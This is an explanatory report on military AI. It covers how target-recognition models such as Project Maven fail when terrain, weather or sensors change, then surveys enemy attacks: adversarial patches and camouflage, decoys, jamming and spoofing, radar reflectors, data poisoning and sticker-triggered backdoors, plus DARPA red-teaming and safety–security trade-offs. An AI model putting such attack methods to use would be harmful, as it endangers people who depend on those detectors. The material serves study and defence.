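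Models that had improved in dry, dusty country performed worse in the Philippines. The Economist's review of the book, *Point, click, destroy* (2026), reports that their success rate was 70 per cent in Afghanistan but only 30 per cent in the Philippines, because the background was now dense green vegetation instead of pale, dusty earth. In an interview with The Wire China, Manson gave the Philippine figure as "30 percent accuracy or lower" and said that the objects were different as well as the background. The radar experiments showed a similar fall when the scene changed. The models may have learned to rely on the pale ground behind people, but separating that effect from the change in objects would require a test with the background hidden.

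Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 changed the conditions again. The US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to look for Russian forces and passed their locations to the Ukrainians. According to The Wire China, detection scores fell to between 10 and 30 per cent. The models could not recognise objects in snow. They also could not tell an intact tank from one with its turret blown off, so they could not be used to check whether a strike had worked. More pictures of snowy tanks would not have fixed this second problem, because snow changes only how a tank looks, while a missing turret also changes the correct classification, since a wreck is no longer a target.

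The corps' staff collected more satellite images, including some of the long line of Russian tanks on the road to Kyiv, and asked Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and other suppliers for better models. Scores began to recover, but Manson's accounts differ on how long this took. *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), a podcast with a machine-made transcript, describes retraining "overnight", while in The Wire China Manson stresses that the recovery "took time". A supplier may well be able to retrain a model in a night once the images are ready, but preparing them is slow. A single model might need 10,000 accurately labelled images, according to *Point, click, destroy*. Labelling had been a problem from the start, when volunteers from the armed forces did it inconsistently and sometimes scrawled swear words on the images.

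Kraus writes that by May 2022, after some early technical difficulties, the corps was frequently sending the Ukrainians possible targets, which it called "points of interest". This suggests that the corps took up to three months to go from failing models to supplying these regularly, although some of the difficulties may not have involved recognition. Manson worries that an army would most want AI in the opening days of a war, when its models are least likely to suit the terrain and the enemy's equipment.

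If figures that Bloomberg published in 2024 describe the newer models, retraining did not remove the problem with snow. According to York (2024), in *NYT*, an article in the Kyiv Independent, soldiers correctly identified a tank 84 per cent of the time and Maven about 60 per cent, falling to 30 per cent in snow. These figures are more than two years old and are weak evidence about current models. They also don't include a score for soldiers in snow, so it is unclear how much of Maven's drop was due to the model and how much to pictures that are hard for anyone. The figures may not be independent of the book, because Manson covers Maven for Bloomberg.

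False alarms also continued. Long after Maven arrived in Ukraine, it still produced ten incorrect detections for every square kilometre it assessed, according to *Point, click, destroy*, which would mean 1,000 in an area 10 kilometres by 10. On its busiest day the corps passed 267 points of interest to the Ukrainians, so people must have been discarding most of what the models found. The system's usefulness depended on how well they did this. Kraus quotes an officer who described agreeing with the software in a rapid "Accept. Accept. Accept.", which gives reason to doubt that the checking was careful.

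The corps also relied mostly on people to notice when conditions had changed. In interviews for *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), members of the corps and its contractors recalled that soldiers saw the models do worse as the weather shifted. The soldiers consulted the developers, who could quickly improve the models for different kinds of weather because the corps developed its software in 90-day cycles, each tied to an exercise in which the developers took part. Probasco set out to learn from a success and gives no scores from before or after the change, so the size of the improvement is unknown. The method also requires soldiers to recognize wrong labels themselves, which is much harder with radar images than with photographs.

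### Right a quarter of the time

Software may give little warning when it fails, as an experimental target-recognition model at the US Air Force showed. *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, a Defense One article, reports a description of the test by Major General Daniel Simpson, then a senior intelligence officer. The model first received data from a sensor that looked for a single surface-to-surface missile at a slanting angle. When it then received data from another sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost directly above, it was right about 25 per cent of the time.

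The 90 per cent in the title was the model's average confidence in its answers on the new data, not an earlier test result. Anyone who relied on it would have expected about 10 mistakes in every 100 answers, but there were about 75. A rule that sent only low-confidence answers to a human analyst would have caught few of these mistakes. Simpson found this overconfidence more worrying than the low accuracy and blamed the training data rather than the algorithm.

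The sensor, the viewing angle and the number of missiles all changed at once in this test, so it is impossible to tell which caused the failure. The radar experiments make the angle a plausible cause, but this model may not have used radar. The only public source is a general's short account, which omits the number of images and the scoring method. It shows that a model can be confidently wrong under new conditions, but it is too little evidence to treat 25 per cent as typical. More data from other angles would probably help. However, Defense One points out that while developers of driverless cars can film more pedestrians, pictures of Chinese or Russian missiles are hard to get.

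### Boats and drones

A model that runs on a boat or drone depends on what that vehicle's own camera sees. In 2023 the Pentagon began a large effort to collect pictures of Chinese ships, with a possible war over Taiwan in mind, and used them to train recognition models. In the summer of 2025, officials showed the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, Dan Caine, that a model could recognise a Chinese destroyer. But Manson told The Wire China that on a boat with only one camera, a drop of sea spray on the lens could make the software lose track of a ship. If water hides the ship, more training pictures will not help much but a second lens would, so the problem is partly one of boat design.

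On the podcast with Bateman, Manson's overall verdict is that automatic target recognition "has not been successful" on these drones. Some of the causes are unrelated to changed conditions. Models arrived late and were difficult to fit onto many different craft, and manufacturers preferred their own software, although Manson understands that they had trained it on much less data. The verdict covers the whole effort to put recognition on drones, so it is not a measure of how often a working model fails at sea.

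In one test, an autonomous boat being towed accidentally switched into autonomous mode, turned and headed for the towing boat. The captain ended up in the water with a rope, in the path of the autonomous boat. The organisers stopped the test and wrote new safety procedures. As far as is known, recognition played no part in the accident. It was closer to the loss of the F/A-18, because in both cases people acted as if the machine were not in automatic mode when it was. Towing is also a routine operation that is easy to leave out of a list of missions.

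Another American project, called Whiplash, turned jet skis into armed autonomous craft. The CIA smuggled rudimentary versions into Ukraine for trials, and a jet ski later washed up in Turkey, which alarmed Pentagon officials. The cause is not public. It may have been a failure of the software, the engine or the radio link.

Public evidence on Ukraine's own drones consists more of reports that they use AI than of measured results. York quotes an unnamed source who told CNN that long-range drones compare their surroundings with stored satellite and terrain data, and so hit targets to within metres despite jamming. Even if this is accurate, the task is fairly easy, because an oil refinery stays in place and looks much the same from week to week, whereas a tank moves, hides and can look different when damaged. Manson considers drones that find, identify and attack a target by themselves much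 harder to build than those common in Ukraine. Many Ukrainian drones avoid the need for such autonomy by trailing a fibre-optic cable, which keeps the operator in control when radio fails, but American planners do not expect cables to work over the sea around Taiwan.

Some officials would accept a higher error rate at sea. They argue that civilian ships would have had time to leave a declared war zone, and that a weapon that missed there would hit water. This makes the absence of civilian and friendly ships part of the weapon's operating envelope. A fishing crew that did not hear the warning, or a friendly ship that strayed into the area, would take the weapon outside that envelope. The recognition model would then have to distinguish these ships from targets, but officials who accept more errors are already assuming that it might not.

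### Which failures become public

The British inquiry took place because the Tornado left wreckage, a flight recorder and two dead airmen from an allied country. When an analyst ignores a false label, there is no such evidence to prompt an inquiry. Hawley mentions anecdotal reports that Patriot had nearly hit friendly aircraft as early as the 1991 Gulf War, but the Army came away from that war with more faith in the system. If those near misses had led to inquiries, the crews of 2003 might have been trained differently.

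Project Maven is harder still to examine. Its budget is secret and, as Kraus notes, it has for years been exempt from reporters' requests under the Freedom of Information Act. Manson got round this with hundreds of interviews, but Kraus wonders whether the book's sources sometimes offered a curated view. Most of the bad figures above come from Manson's reporting, so the sources did not simply hide failures. But many of the people who built Maven had a reason to talk about early failures. Manson recounts in *Inside the rise of Project Maven and AI warfare* that Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who ran the project, argued that the only way to improve AI was to use it in war before it was reliable. Stories of models that failed and then recovered support that argument. Such interviews are less likely to mention models that failed and stayed bad, or that nobody checked.

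Successes are reported just as unevenly. In Somalia, a model spotted a person hiding in bushes whom no analyst had seen. In another case, an analyst took 40 seconds to notice a shepherd walking into the area of a planned drone strike. When the team later ran Maven on the same video, it detected the man in under a second. Neither account includes a count of the people the models missed. A model that keeps working as before on new terrain is unlikely to be reported, so the public record probably understates how often this happens.

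For these reasons, nobody outside the armed forces can work out how often military models fail when conditions change. They would need a count of all deployments, including the uneventful ones, and a check of the models' answers against the truth. American commanders have published how many targets they struck in Iran in 2026, but that number does not show how often the software was wrong. The missing figures may be in classified files, though some may not exist. Maven's early team struggled to say whether its models were better or worse than people, because it had no measure of how well people did the same job.

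## How can an enemy exploit the same weakness?

Snow in Ukraine and jungle in the Philippines happened to differ from the conditions in which recognition models were trained. An enemy can deliberately exploit this weakness by changing the scene in front of the sensor, interfering with its signals, planting false examples in the training data or tampering with the software. The enemy needs only some ground to change the scene, or a transmitter to interfere with the signals. Corrupting the data or the software requires access through the people or companies that build the system, perhaps years before anyone uses it.

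### Why small alterations can have large effects

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered to make a model get it wrong. A simplified model shows why the alteration can be tiny. Suppose the model multiplies each of 10,000 pixel values by a weight of either 0.01 or −0.01, adds the results, and labels the image "tank" if the total is above zero. Random noise of 0.01 per pixel typically shifts the total by about 0.01, because the increases and decreases mostly cancel. But an enemy who knows the weights can add 0.01 to every pixel with a positive weight and subtract 0.01 from every pixel with a negative one. This shifts the total by 1, a hundred times as much. Real networks are more complicated but have a similar weakness.

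An enemy without the weights can build a substitute model, find an alteration that fools the substitute, and hope that it also fools the real model. *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, a study by Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues for the American research organisation RAND, measured how much less effective attacks are when the attacker knows less about the model. The small network in the study labelled 73 per cent of ordinary pictures correctly. Attackers with an exact copy of the network reduced that to 8 per cent. Attackers who had the training data but not the network's design reduced it to 16 per cent, and those who had neither reduced it to 18 per cent.

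Secrecy therefore gave little protection in this experiment. However, the pictures were only 32 pixels on each side, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that their uniformity made a good substitute unusually easy to build. The attackers could also edit every pixel, whereas an enemy who has not broken into the drone's computer has to paint or print something and wait for the camera to photograph it.

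### Printed patterns on real vehicles

Zhang and colleagues tested whether printed patches could hide a Jeep from three detectors, which they knew in full when they designed the patches. They drove the Jeep through desert and dense foliage while a drone filmed it from up to 400 feet (about 120 metres). Detection fell almost to zero when they added the patches to the video digitally, but the printed patches worked only when the drone was below about 100 feet, because from higher up the camera could not resolve the pattern. They concluded that hiding something from distant surveillance aircraft might take a pattern the size of a football field, which no moving vehicle can carry.

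Patches have worked from somewhat greater distances. In *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector* (2021), researchers put printed patches on three cars and filmed them from 40 and 60 metres away. The detector's average confidence score for the cars fell by 25 to 80 per cent. In one car park, it fell by 79 per cent for a blue car in the shade but by 25 per cent for a white car in the sun. A design that surrounded the car instead of sitting on it did best in computer tests but worse outdoors. Random patterns also lowered the scores in the computer tests, by 22 to 51 per cent. The outdoor trials used only optimised patches, so it is unclear how much of the outdoor effect a random pattern would have had.

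Newer methods cover the whole vehicle and are designed to keep working as the light and angle change. *R-PGA* (2026) does this by concentrating on the conditions in which its camouflage performs worst. The paper tested the camouflage with printed stickers on a 1:24 scale model car, using about 1,200 photographs. It measured the detector's average precision, a score from 0 to 1 that falls with both missed vehicles and false detections. The camouflage reduced the score from 0.91 to 0.28, while earlier methods left it between 0.33 and 0.83. In normal light, the score was 0.18 with the new camouflage and 0.23 with GCAC, an earlier design. In low light, it was 0.36 with the new camouflage and 0.82 with GCAC.

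The camera in these tests was much closer than in most military surveillance, at 20 to 50 centimetres from the model car, equivalent to about 5 to 12 metres from a real one. The designers built the camouflage to defeat YOLOv3, a detector from 2018. In simulation, they also tried the camouflage on two larger detectors that it was not built to defeat. DINO's score fell from 0.90 to 0.74, and GLIP's fell from 0.94 to 0.67. The camouflage weakened both detectors, but they still found most of the cars.

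Bright patterns are also easy for people to notice. *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (2026) describes patterns meant to look unremarkable to people, which also fooled detectors they were not designed for. But the method treats camouflage as a change to a flat picture and does not account for the vehicle's shape, its materials or a moving viewpoint. *VFACamou* (Yan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports success with patterned clothing that hides people from detectors as they move and the light changes, but still calls such camouflage "highly challenging" when a drone is watching.

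All these tests scored a detector on single images. A finished product processes the detections further, which can defeat an attack that works on the detector. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested published methods for hiding road signs with stickers on four car models on sale in the United States. The attacks had no effect in 28 of the 30 combinations of car, sign and method, but worked every time in the other two. The overall success rate was 6.7 per cent, compared with an average of 51.6 per cent in the original papers.

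### Why decoys are easier than hiding

Wang and colleagues traced much of the difference to the cars' memory. Once one of these cars has detected a sign, it remembers the sign until it has driven past. A sticker that hides the sign therefore has to work at every moment when the car might detect it, whereas a fake sign has to fool the car only once. If an attack succeeds with probability q at each of n independent looks, then

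chance of hiding a real object = qⁿ

chance of planting a false one = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

With q = 0.9 and ten looks, hiding succeeds about 35 per cent of the time and planting almost always. In a similar calculation for drone video, Zhang and colleagues found that even if a patch hid a vehicle in 99 per cent of frames, a detector working at 30 frames a second would find the vehicle about every 3.3 seconds, often enough for software to follow it. Both calculations underestimate how often hiding succeeds, because they treat successive looks as independent. Neighbouring frames show the vehicle from almost the same angle, so a pattern that works in one will probably work in the next.

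The same reasoning suggests that decoys deserve more attention than hidden vehicles. To use inflatable tanks, an enemy needs to know what the other side's sensors look for, but little or nothing about the model. Over the winter town, the drone raised 19 correct flags and about 40 false ones. If the enemy adds 60 decoys and the software flags them as readily as real tanks, it raises another 57 false flags, and the share of correct flags falls from about a third to a sixth. Operators then waste time on decoys or stop trusting the software. But when somebody recognises a decoy, the developers get a picture to train on, which they don't get from a vehicle that stays hidden.

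### Jamming and false signals

Jamming means drowning out a radio signal with a stronger one. The enemy needs to know roughly which frequencies the system uses and have a powerful enough transmitter within range. False positioning, or spoofing, uses counterfeit satellite signals to make a receiver calculate the wrong location. Both can take a drone outside its operating envelope without affecting its recognition model. A jammed drone may lose contact with its operator, and a spoofed one may search the wrong village.

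Daniel Patt of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, told Congress in 2024 that American Excalibur artillery shells, which steer by satellite navigation, hit their targets about 70 per cent of the time when Ukraine first used them. Six weeks later, after Russian forces had adapted their jamming, the rate was 6 per cent. Excalibur does not use machine learning, but any system that depends on satellite navigation can be jammed in the same way. A test carried out before the enemy adapted would not have predicted the drop.

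An enemy can also interfere with radar images. A corner reflector is a cheap metal shape that sends radar waves straight back and appears as a bright spot. Zhang and colleagues simulated foot-wide reflectors on top of vehicles in radar images, and the detector's average precision fell from 57 to 32 per cent. Reflectors scattered at random had no effect. After the team retrained the model on images with reflectors, its average precision was 56 per cent, so the trick would stop working once the other side noticed it and retrained. Reflectors also draw attention to the place they are meant to protect. Transmitters that record radar pulses and send back altered ones might do more, because they can add false objects to the image and deceive people as well as software. Patriot crews faced an accidental version of this in 2003, when interference produced a track for a missile that did not exist.

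Zhang and colleagues also compared a sophisticated attack on audio with crude ones. Their software identified Mandarin speakers correctly 82 per cent of the time. A carefully calculated, almost inaudible alteration lowered this to 70 per cent, ordinary static to 56, and a slightly reduced sampling rate, which listeners did not notice, to 32. The comparison is not quite fair, because the sophisticated attack was built to fool software that transcribes speech, not software that identifies the speaker. Still, an enemy who could get this result by degrading a recording would have little reason to develop a sophisticated attack.

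### Poisoned data and borrowed software

Data poisoning means planting false or manipulated data where a model will learn from it. The enemy needs no access to the finished system, but must know or guess where the developers collect their data and be able to put something there. Such places include public image collections and the battlefield. National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023) warns that an enemy can use camouflage and deception to corrupt the data on which a force retrains its models. Programmes such as Maven are exposed to this risk, because its models recovered in Ukraine partly through retraining on fresh images, and enemy units control what many of those images show.

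Some poisoning only lowers accuracy, which ordinary tests can reveal. A backdoor is harder to find because the model behaves normally until a trigger chosen by the attacker appears. In a 2017 experiment, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg added pictures of stop signs with a small sticker to a training set and labelled them as speed limits. The network classified ordinary signs about as accurately as one trained on clean data, but it classified more than 90 per cent of stop signs with the sticker as speed limits. Testers cannot search for every possible trigger, because even a square of 10 by 10 black or white pixels can form 2¹⁰⁰ patterns, or about 10³⁰.

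The experiment also shows why software from outside suppliers is a risk. Developers often start from a model that somebody else has trained and adapt it to their own task. When Gu and colleagues adapted their corrupted network to Swedish road signs, the backdoor survived, and the trigger still reduced accuracy by about 25 per cent on average. A military developer who downloads a general vision model and retrains it on images of tanks could inherit a backdoor in the same way.

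An enemy who can get into the computers may not bother to attack the AI model itself. The National Academies committee judged that ordinary threats, such as software flaws, disloyal insiders and network intrusions, frequently outweigh the new ones from AI. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) likewise concludes that, given access, conventional cyber-attacks on an AI system are often more practical than mathematical attacks on its model. For example, an intruder who can delete a detection before it reaches the screen doesn't need to repaint a tank to fool the model. Attacks on the model are more attractive to an enemy who wants to stay unnoticed, because a deleted file can leave traces in a log, while a wrong label looks like an ordinary mistake.

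### Attackers who only change their methods

An enemy can defeat a model without knowing that it exists. Security software uses machine learning to detect network intrusions and malicious programs. Criminals and hostile states keep changing their methods, usually to get past defences in general, so a detector trained on last year's intrusions gradually gets worse at spotting this year's. Legitimate traffic also changes when people join an organisation or install new programs. Steier, Van Hegewald and colleagues (2024) studied this decline for the US Air Force in *Understanding the Limits of Artificial Intelligence for Warfighters* and found significant shift in standard datasets for both intrusion and malware detection.

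Steier and colleagues recommend measuring how quickly a detector's performance declines by splitting the data by date, training the detector on an early part and testing it on later parts. Suppose a detector trained on January's data catches 96 per cent of intrusions in February, 93 per cent in March and 90 per cent in April. Its data decay rate, as they call it, is three percentage points a month. If its owners can't accept less than 84 per cent, its shelf life runs out after June, and they will have to retrain it completely. This estimate assumes a steady decline, but a new method of attack could suddenly shorten the detector's shelf life.

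Steier and colleagues also suggest standard statistical checks such as the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares old and new data without needing to know which connections were hostile. For some measured quantity, such as how long connections last, let F(x) be the share of connections with a value of x or less. The test finds the largest gap between the two periods:

D = max |F_old(x) − F_new(x)|.

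If 30 per cent of connections used to last under a second and 55 per cent do now, D is at least 0.25. D can be large for a harmless reason, such as a new office program, and it can stay small during an attack, because intruders who learn to imitate normal traffic hardly change the distribution.

Steier and colleagues point out that training only on recent data, the obvious remedy, leaves fewer examples to learn from and so limits how good the detector can become. Published scores can hide the problem. Pendlebury, Jordaney and colleagues (2024), in *TESSERACT*, argue that malware detectors with reported scores of up to 0.99 out of 1 owed part of their success to unrealistic tests, in which the proportion of malware or the order of dates did not match real use. A detector trained on programs from after the test period has information it would not have in real use.

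A detector can also become easier to attack directly as it ages. In *Adversarial Vulnerability Under Temporal Concept Drift* (2026), a study of malware on Android phones, accuracy on both ordinary and deliberately altered programs fell as the gap between training and test dates grew. In some set-ups, a larger share of attacks also succeeded. Regular retraining reduced the loss but did not remove it. An armed force that delays an update may therefore lose security as well as accuracy.

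### How much this matters in war

The philosopher David Danks argued in IEEE Spectrum that careful alterations are rare in civilian life because they take effort, but that an enemy has the time, energy and ability to make them. Armed forces also want to send autonomous systems to the places most dangerous for soldiers, where the enemy has most control over the surroundings. People can often see through tricks that fool a model, but no staff is large enough to check all the surveillance data that models now sort. Harvard's Belfer Center had already named the military as one of five areas most exposed to such attacks.

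Zhang and colleagues concluded that attacks designed to hide objects pose less risk to the American military than academic research implies. An enemy cannot control the height or angle from which a drone looks, and simpler methods are usually available. Smoke, nets and static work on many models, and often on people too, and the enemy doesn't need to build a substitute model first. Using several kinds of sensor makes hiding even harder, because a printed pattern that fools a camera has no effect on radar.

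The Jeep trial, the failed road-sign attacks and the resistance of larger models to the 2026 camouflage all favour Zhang and colleagues' conclusion for a moving vehicle observed from high altitude. That conclusion does not extend to decoys, which they deliberately left out. It is also less reassuring for small attack drones, which pass through the last 30 metres before they strike, within the range at which the printed patches worked. Averages can also mislead, because two road-sign attacks worked every time, and an enemy who has captured a drone can keep testing patterns on it and use only one that works.

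Both sides would learn most from attacks on complete military systems in the field, and the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, has moved in that direction. Its first large programme on the subject, Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD), concentrated on defences because, according to DARPA's *GARD*, attacks need ever less knowledge of the target and keep getting stronger against countermeasures. In December 2021, DARPA released the programme's testbed, datasets and tools to the public (DARPA, 2021). DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024) reports that defensive tools from the programme later went to the Pentagon's chief AI office. Neither the release nor the transfer shows how well the tools protect a system in the field.

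The later programme, Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER), is building a red team, a group that plays the enemy, to attack systems that could enter service within one to three years. DARPA's *SABER* acknowledges that nobody has demonstrated these attacks in operational settings and that the risks "remain largely unknown". This only partly supports the sceptics, because few people have been in a position to try. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) requires the red team to consider effects on several sensors, including the ground vehicle's cameras and laser rangefinders and the drone's cameras and thermal imagers. The programme's manager, Nathaniel Bastian, said in SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming* that earlier work had focused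 too much on the model and neglected the surroundings, sensors, data and radio links.

The plan allows four months for preparation and nine for exercises against ground vehicles, followed by a similar round against drones. In February 2026, Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026) reported a $3.9 million contract for the programme. If the timetable began with that contract, the exercises against drones will not start until spring 2027.

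## When do safety and security support each other, and when do they conflict?

A defence against enemies also changes what a system does when no enemy is near. Retraining the drone's software to resist printed patterns will also change some of the labels it gives to ordinary lorries. An encrypted radio link that keeps intruders out can also shut out an operator who has the wrong key. Engineers have dealt with similar side effects for much longer in pipelines, power stations and aircraft.

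### Four relations

The engineering literature distinguishes four relations between safety and security: dependence, reinforcement, conflict and independence. *A Model-based Approach to Interdependency between Safety and Security in ICS* (Li and Hankin, 2015) traces the list to a 2010 paper by Ludovic Piètre-Cambacédès and Marc Bouissou. Later work often uses the definitions in *A survey of approaches combining safety and security for industrial control systems* (Kriaa, Piètre-Cambacédès and colleagues, 2015).

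Safety can depend on security. When an aircraft gives the right answer to an encrypted radio query, an air defence crew treats it as friendly and holds its fire. This protects friendly pilots only while the codes stay secret, because an enemy who steals them can give the same answer. The British science ministry, as quoted in Innovate UK Business Connect's *AI Security Webinar* (2025), calls cyber security "an essential precondition for the safety of AI systems". FHNW (2026), a Swiss university of applied sciences, cites a finding that death rates among hospital patients rise by 20 to 35 per cent during ransomware attacks, in which criminals lock an organisation's computers and demand payment. Security can also depend on safety. If an ordinary software fault makes a drone crash behind enemy lines, the enemy gets a copy of its recognition model.

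Safety and security reinforce each other when a measure that improves one also helps the other, or at least does it no harm. For example, the volunteers who labelled Project Maven's first images were inconsistent. Having a second person check every label would remove honest mistakes and also make it harder for an enemy to plant false labels. Safety and security engineers can also share paperwork. Kondeva, Cârlan and colleagues (2019) point out in *On Computer-Aided Techniques for Supporting Safety and Security Co-Engineering* that a safety assessment shows security engineers what most needs protection, because it lists the hazards that a cyber-attack must not trigger.

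Safety and security conflict when a measure improves one but weakens the other. The textbook example is a locked door, which stops burglars but can trap people in a fire. Karanikas (2018) mentions the locked cockpit door, which keeps hijackers out but can also keep out a crew member who is trying to help a sick pilot.

Nuclear weapons are the best-known military case. A weapon must always work when the proper authority orders its use, even if an enemy has tried to disable it, and must never explode otherwise, whether by accident or in the hands of a thief. Designers call this requirement "always/never". Any lock that prevents an unwanted explosion can also fail to open when the order comes. Suppose ten devices must all release before a weapon can explode, and each wrongly stays shut once in 1,000 orders. If they fail independently, the weapon will fail on about 1 per cent of orders, and every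 extra device raises that figure. From the 1960s the United States fitted many of its weapons with coded locks. These made unauthorised use much harder, but an authorised crew then needed a code, which might have to reach them over communications that an enemy could cut. A drone that may fire only after an operator confirms the target has the same problem, because an enemy can prevent it from firing by jamming its link to the operator.

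Safety and security are independent when a measure for one has no effect on the other. For example, a fire-resistant casing around the drone's battery protects the people who store it but does not affect whether an enemy can spoof the drone's satellite signals. Even this needs checking, since the casing's added weight might prevent the drone from carrying a second navigation system.

Whether safety and security support each other or conflict often depends on which threat the engineers consider. Suppose the drone has both a camera and a radar, each of which misses 10 per cent of tanks and mistakes 5 per cent of lorries for tanks, with independent errors. If the software reports a tank only when both sensors detect one, it will mistake just 0.25 per cent of lorries for tanks but miss 19 per cent of real tanks. The rule makes the drone safer for lorry drivers. It also makes decoys less effective,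 because they now have to fool both sensors, but it lets a tank crew hide by fooling only one.

Li and Hankin tried to quantify whether safety and security support each other or conflict. They calculate a system's safety score by counting the listed safe conditions it meets and subtracting the number of unsafe ones, and they score security in the same way. A change is a reinforcement if it raises one score without lowering the other, and a conflict if it raises one and lowers the other. This method can reveal conflicts that a designer has overlooked, but it counts every condition equally, so a minor fault affects the score as much as a disaster.

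The four relations describe how safety and security can interact, but they do not predict which relation will hold. *Model-based Safety and Security Co-analysis* (Kolb, Nicoletti and colleagues, 2021) compared 14 formal methods for analysing safety and security together. It found that the methods mostly merged existing techniques and offered no new way to represent how the two interact or to measure trade-offs between them. The literature may make conflict look more typical than it is. *From antagonisms to synergies* (2025), a review of 213 publications, found that researchers concentrate on cases where one property harms the other and rarely study cases where they help each other.

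### Where the two professions clash

Safety engineers and security engineers also have different habits, and Menon and Vidalis's *Towards the Resolution of Safety and Security Conflicts* lists where these are likely to conflict. For example, safety engineers like to build in redundancy by installing several different devices for the same job, because a fault in one is unlikely to affect the others at the same time. But an attacker can deliberately target all of them, and each extra device brings another supplier that an enemy might infiltrate.

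Safety and security can also conflict over timing. An attacker can sometimes work out a secret key by measuring how long a computer takes to encrypt messages, and adding random delays is one defence. But safety engineers need to know the longest time a computation can take. If the same processor also helps a drone avoid collisions, a random delay might make the drone react too late.

The professions also respond differently to an incident. A security team may want to disconnect a hacked computer immediately and examine it, or to let the attack continue for a while to learn about the attacker. A safety team wants to stop any harm at once, and would rather let a system lose functions gradually than switch it off. If the computer is flying a drone over a town, switching it off could be the most dangerous response. Security teams also put more effort into detection, because an intrusion can go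 unnoticed for months, while accidents are usually obvious. British law requires safety risks to be as low as reasonably practicable, but the rules on cyber security give each organisation more freedom to decide how much risk to accept.

Menon and Vidalis propose to resolve such clashes through defence in depth, which uses overlapping layers of protection so that the failure of one does not bring down the whole system. Both professions accept this principle. Engineers first choose whichever profession's solution suits the case, then add a layer to address the weakness it creates. For the hacked drone, they might keep its flight computer running, as the safety team prefers, and block it from sending commands to other drones. The proposal is sensible but untested, since Menon and Vidalis leave a case study to future work. Extra layers also make a system more complicated, which safety engineers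 try to avoid.

When safety and security conflict, someone also has to decide which profession's solution comes first. *Exploring the Interrelations Between Safety and Security* describes these trade-offs as partly a matter of power between professional groups. Engineers and researchers at a 2024 seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl in Germany found that companies often keep their safety and security teams apart (Troubitsyna, Alvarez and colleagues, 2024, *Methods and Tools for the Engineering and Assurance of Safe Autonomous Systems*). In the talk *AI Security and AI Safety Need a Common System Engineering Approach*, Neal Ziring, a technical director at the US National Security Agency, argues that both should follow the same engineering principles from a model's training to its use in the field, because both depend on how the AI fits into the wider system and how people behave around it.

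### Averages and enemies

Even with a common process, the two professions would calculate risk differently. Safety engineers often multiply the likelihood of a failure by its consequence and treat the two as independent. Menon and Vidalis observe that this doesn't work for attacks, because a worse consequence gives the attacker more reason to try. For example, an important mission makes sabotage more likely but doesn't change the chance of fog.

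Suppose the drone's software mislabels 1 per cent of vehicles in ordinary conditions and 40 per cent in thick grey haze, which occurs on 2 per cent of missions. If the drone sees about the same number of vehicles on every mission, its average error rate is

0.98 × 1% + 0.02 × 40% = 1.78%.

If the highest acceptable rate is 2 per cent, the drone passes. But if an enemy can make the same haze at will with smoke generators, the error rate is 40 per cent whenever the enemy chooses. More generally, if a is the share of missions with haze,

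average error = 1% + 39% × a.

This stays below 2 per cent only if haze occurs on fewer than about 2.6 per cent of missions. The enemy could push the drone over the limit by adding haze to about one more mission in every 180.

The two ways of calculating can also lead to different repairs. Suppose the developers can afford to halve the error rate either in ordinary conditions or in haze. The first option lowers the average error rate to 1.29 per cent, and the second lowers it to 1.38 per cent. A developer who looked only at the average would work on ordinary conditions and leave the enemy a 40 per cent error rate to exploit in haze. Working on haze instead would reduce that rate to 20 per cent.

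Fault trees and attack trees differ in the same way. A fault tree shows which combinations of small failures can cause a large one, and an attack tree shows which combinations of steps can make an attack succeed. Security engineers adopted attack trees in the 1990s as a counterpart to fault trees, which date from the early 1960s. Kolb and colleagues explain that where any one of several events is enough to cause the failure, a fault tree adds their probabilities and subtracts any overlap, while an attack tree takes the largest value because the attacker will choose the most promising route. For the drone, a fault tree would add 0.98 per cent from clear missions and 0.8 per cent from hazy ones to get 1.78 per cent. An attack tree would take the larger of 1 per cent and 40 per cent, which is 40 per cent.

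Neither figure is a forecast, because the enemy may not know about the haze, may lack smoke generators, or may find that the wind blows the smoke away. The figure could also be higher than 40 per cent if an enemy discovers a worse condition that nobody tested. Past missions are a poor guide to how often the haze will occur, since an enemy who knows its effect might save it for the most important attack.

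### When training against attacks strengthens shortcuts

The obvious technical response is adversarial training, in which developers train a model on deliberately altered inputs so that it learns to resist them. *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* (Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi, 2022) found that this can make a model rely more on shortcuts, such as the ground behind a vehicle. The model then becomes harder to attack but more likely to fail when its surroundings change. DARPA's GARD programme partly funded the research.

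Suppose a very small model predicts a number y from two measurements, x₁ and x₂, by calculating w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. The correct answer is always y = x₁, but x₂ equals x₁ throughout the training data, so x₂ works as a shortcut. Weights of (1, 0) use only x₁, while weights of (½, ½) rely equally on x₁ and the shortcut. Both give perfect predictions in training, so training accuracy alone gives no reason to prefer one to the other.

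Now let an attacker add δ₁ to x₁ and δ₂ to x₂, within a budget of δ₁² + δ₂² ≤ ε². Researchers call this an ℓ₂ budget, and it limits the total size of the change. The prediction moves by w₁δ₁ + w₂δ₂, so the largest squared error that the attacker can cause is

ε² × (w₁² + w₂²).

The damage is ε² for (1, 0) and ε²/2 for (½, ½). Relying on the shortcut halves the damage because the attacker has to split the budget between two measurements.

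Then conditions change and x₂ becomes independent of x₁, although both still have a mean of zero and a variance of one. The weights (1, 0) still give the right answer every time. The weights (½, ½) are wrong by ½(x₂ − x₁), so their mean squared error is ¼ × (1 + 1) = 0.5.

| Weights | Squared error in training | Largest squared error under attack | Mean squared error after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
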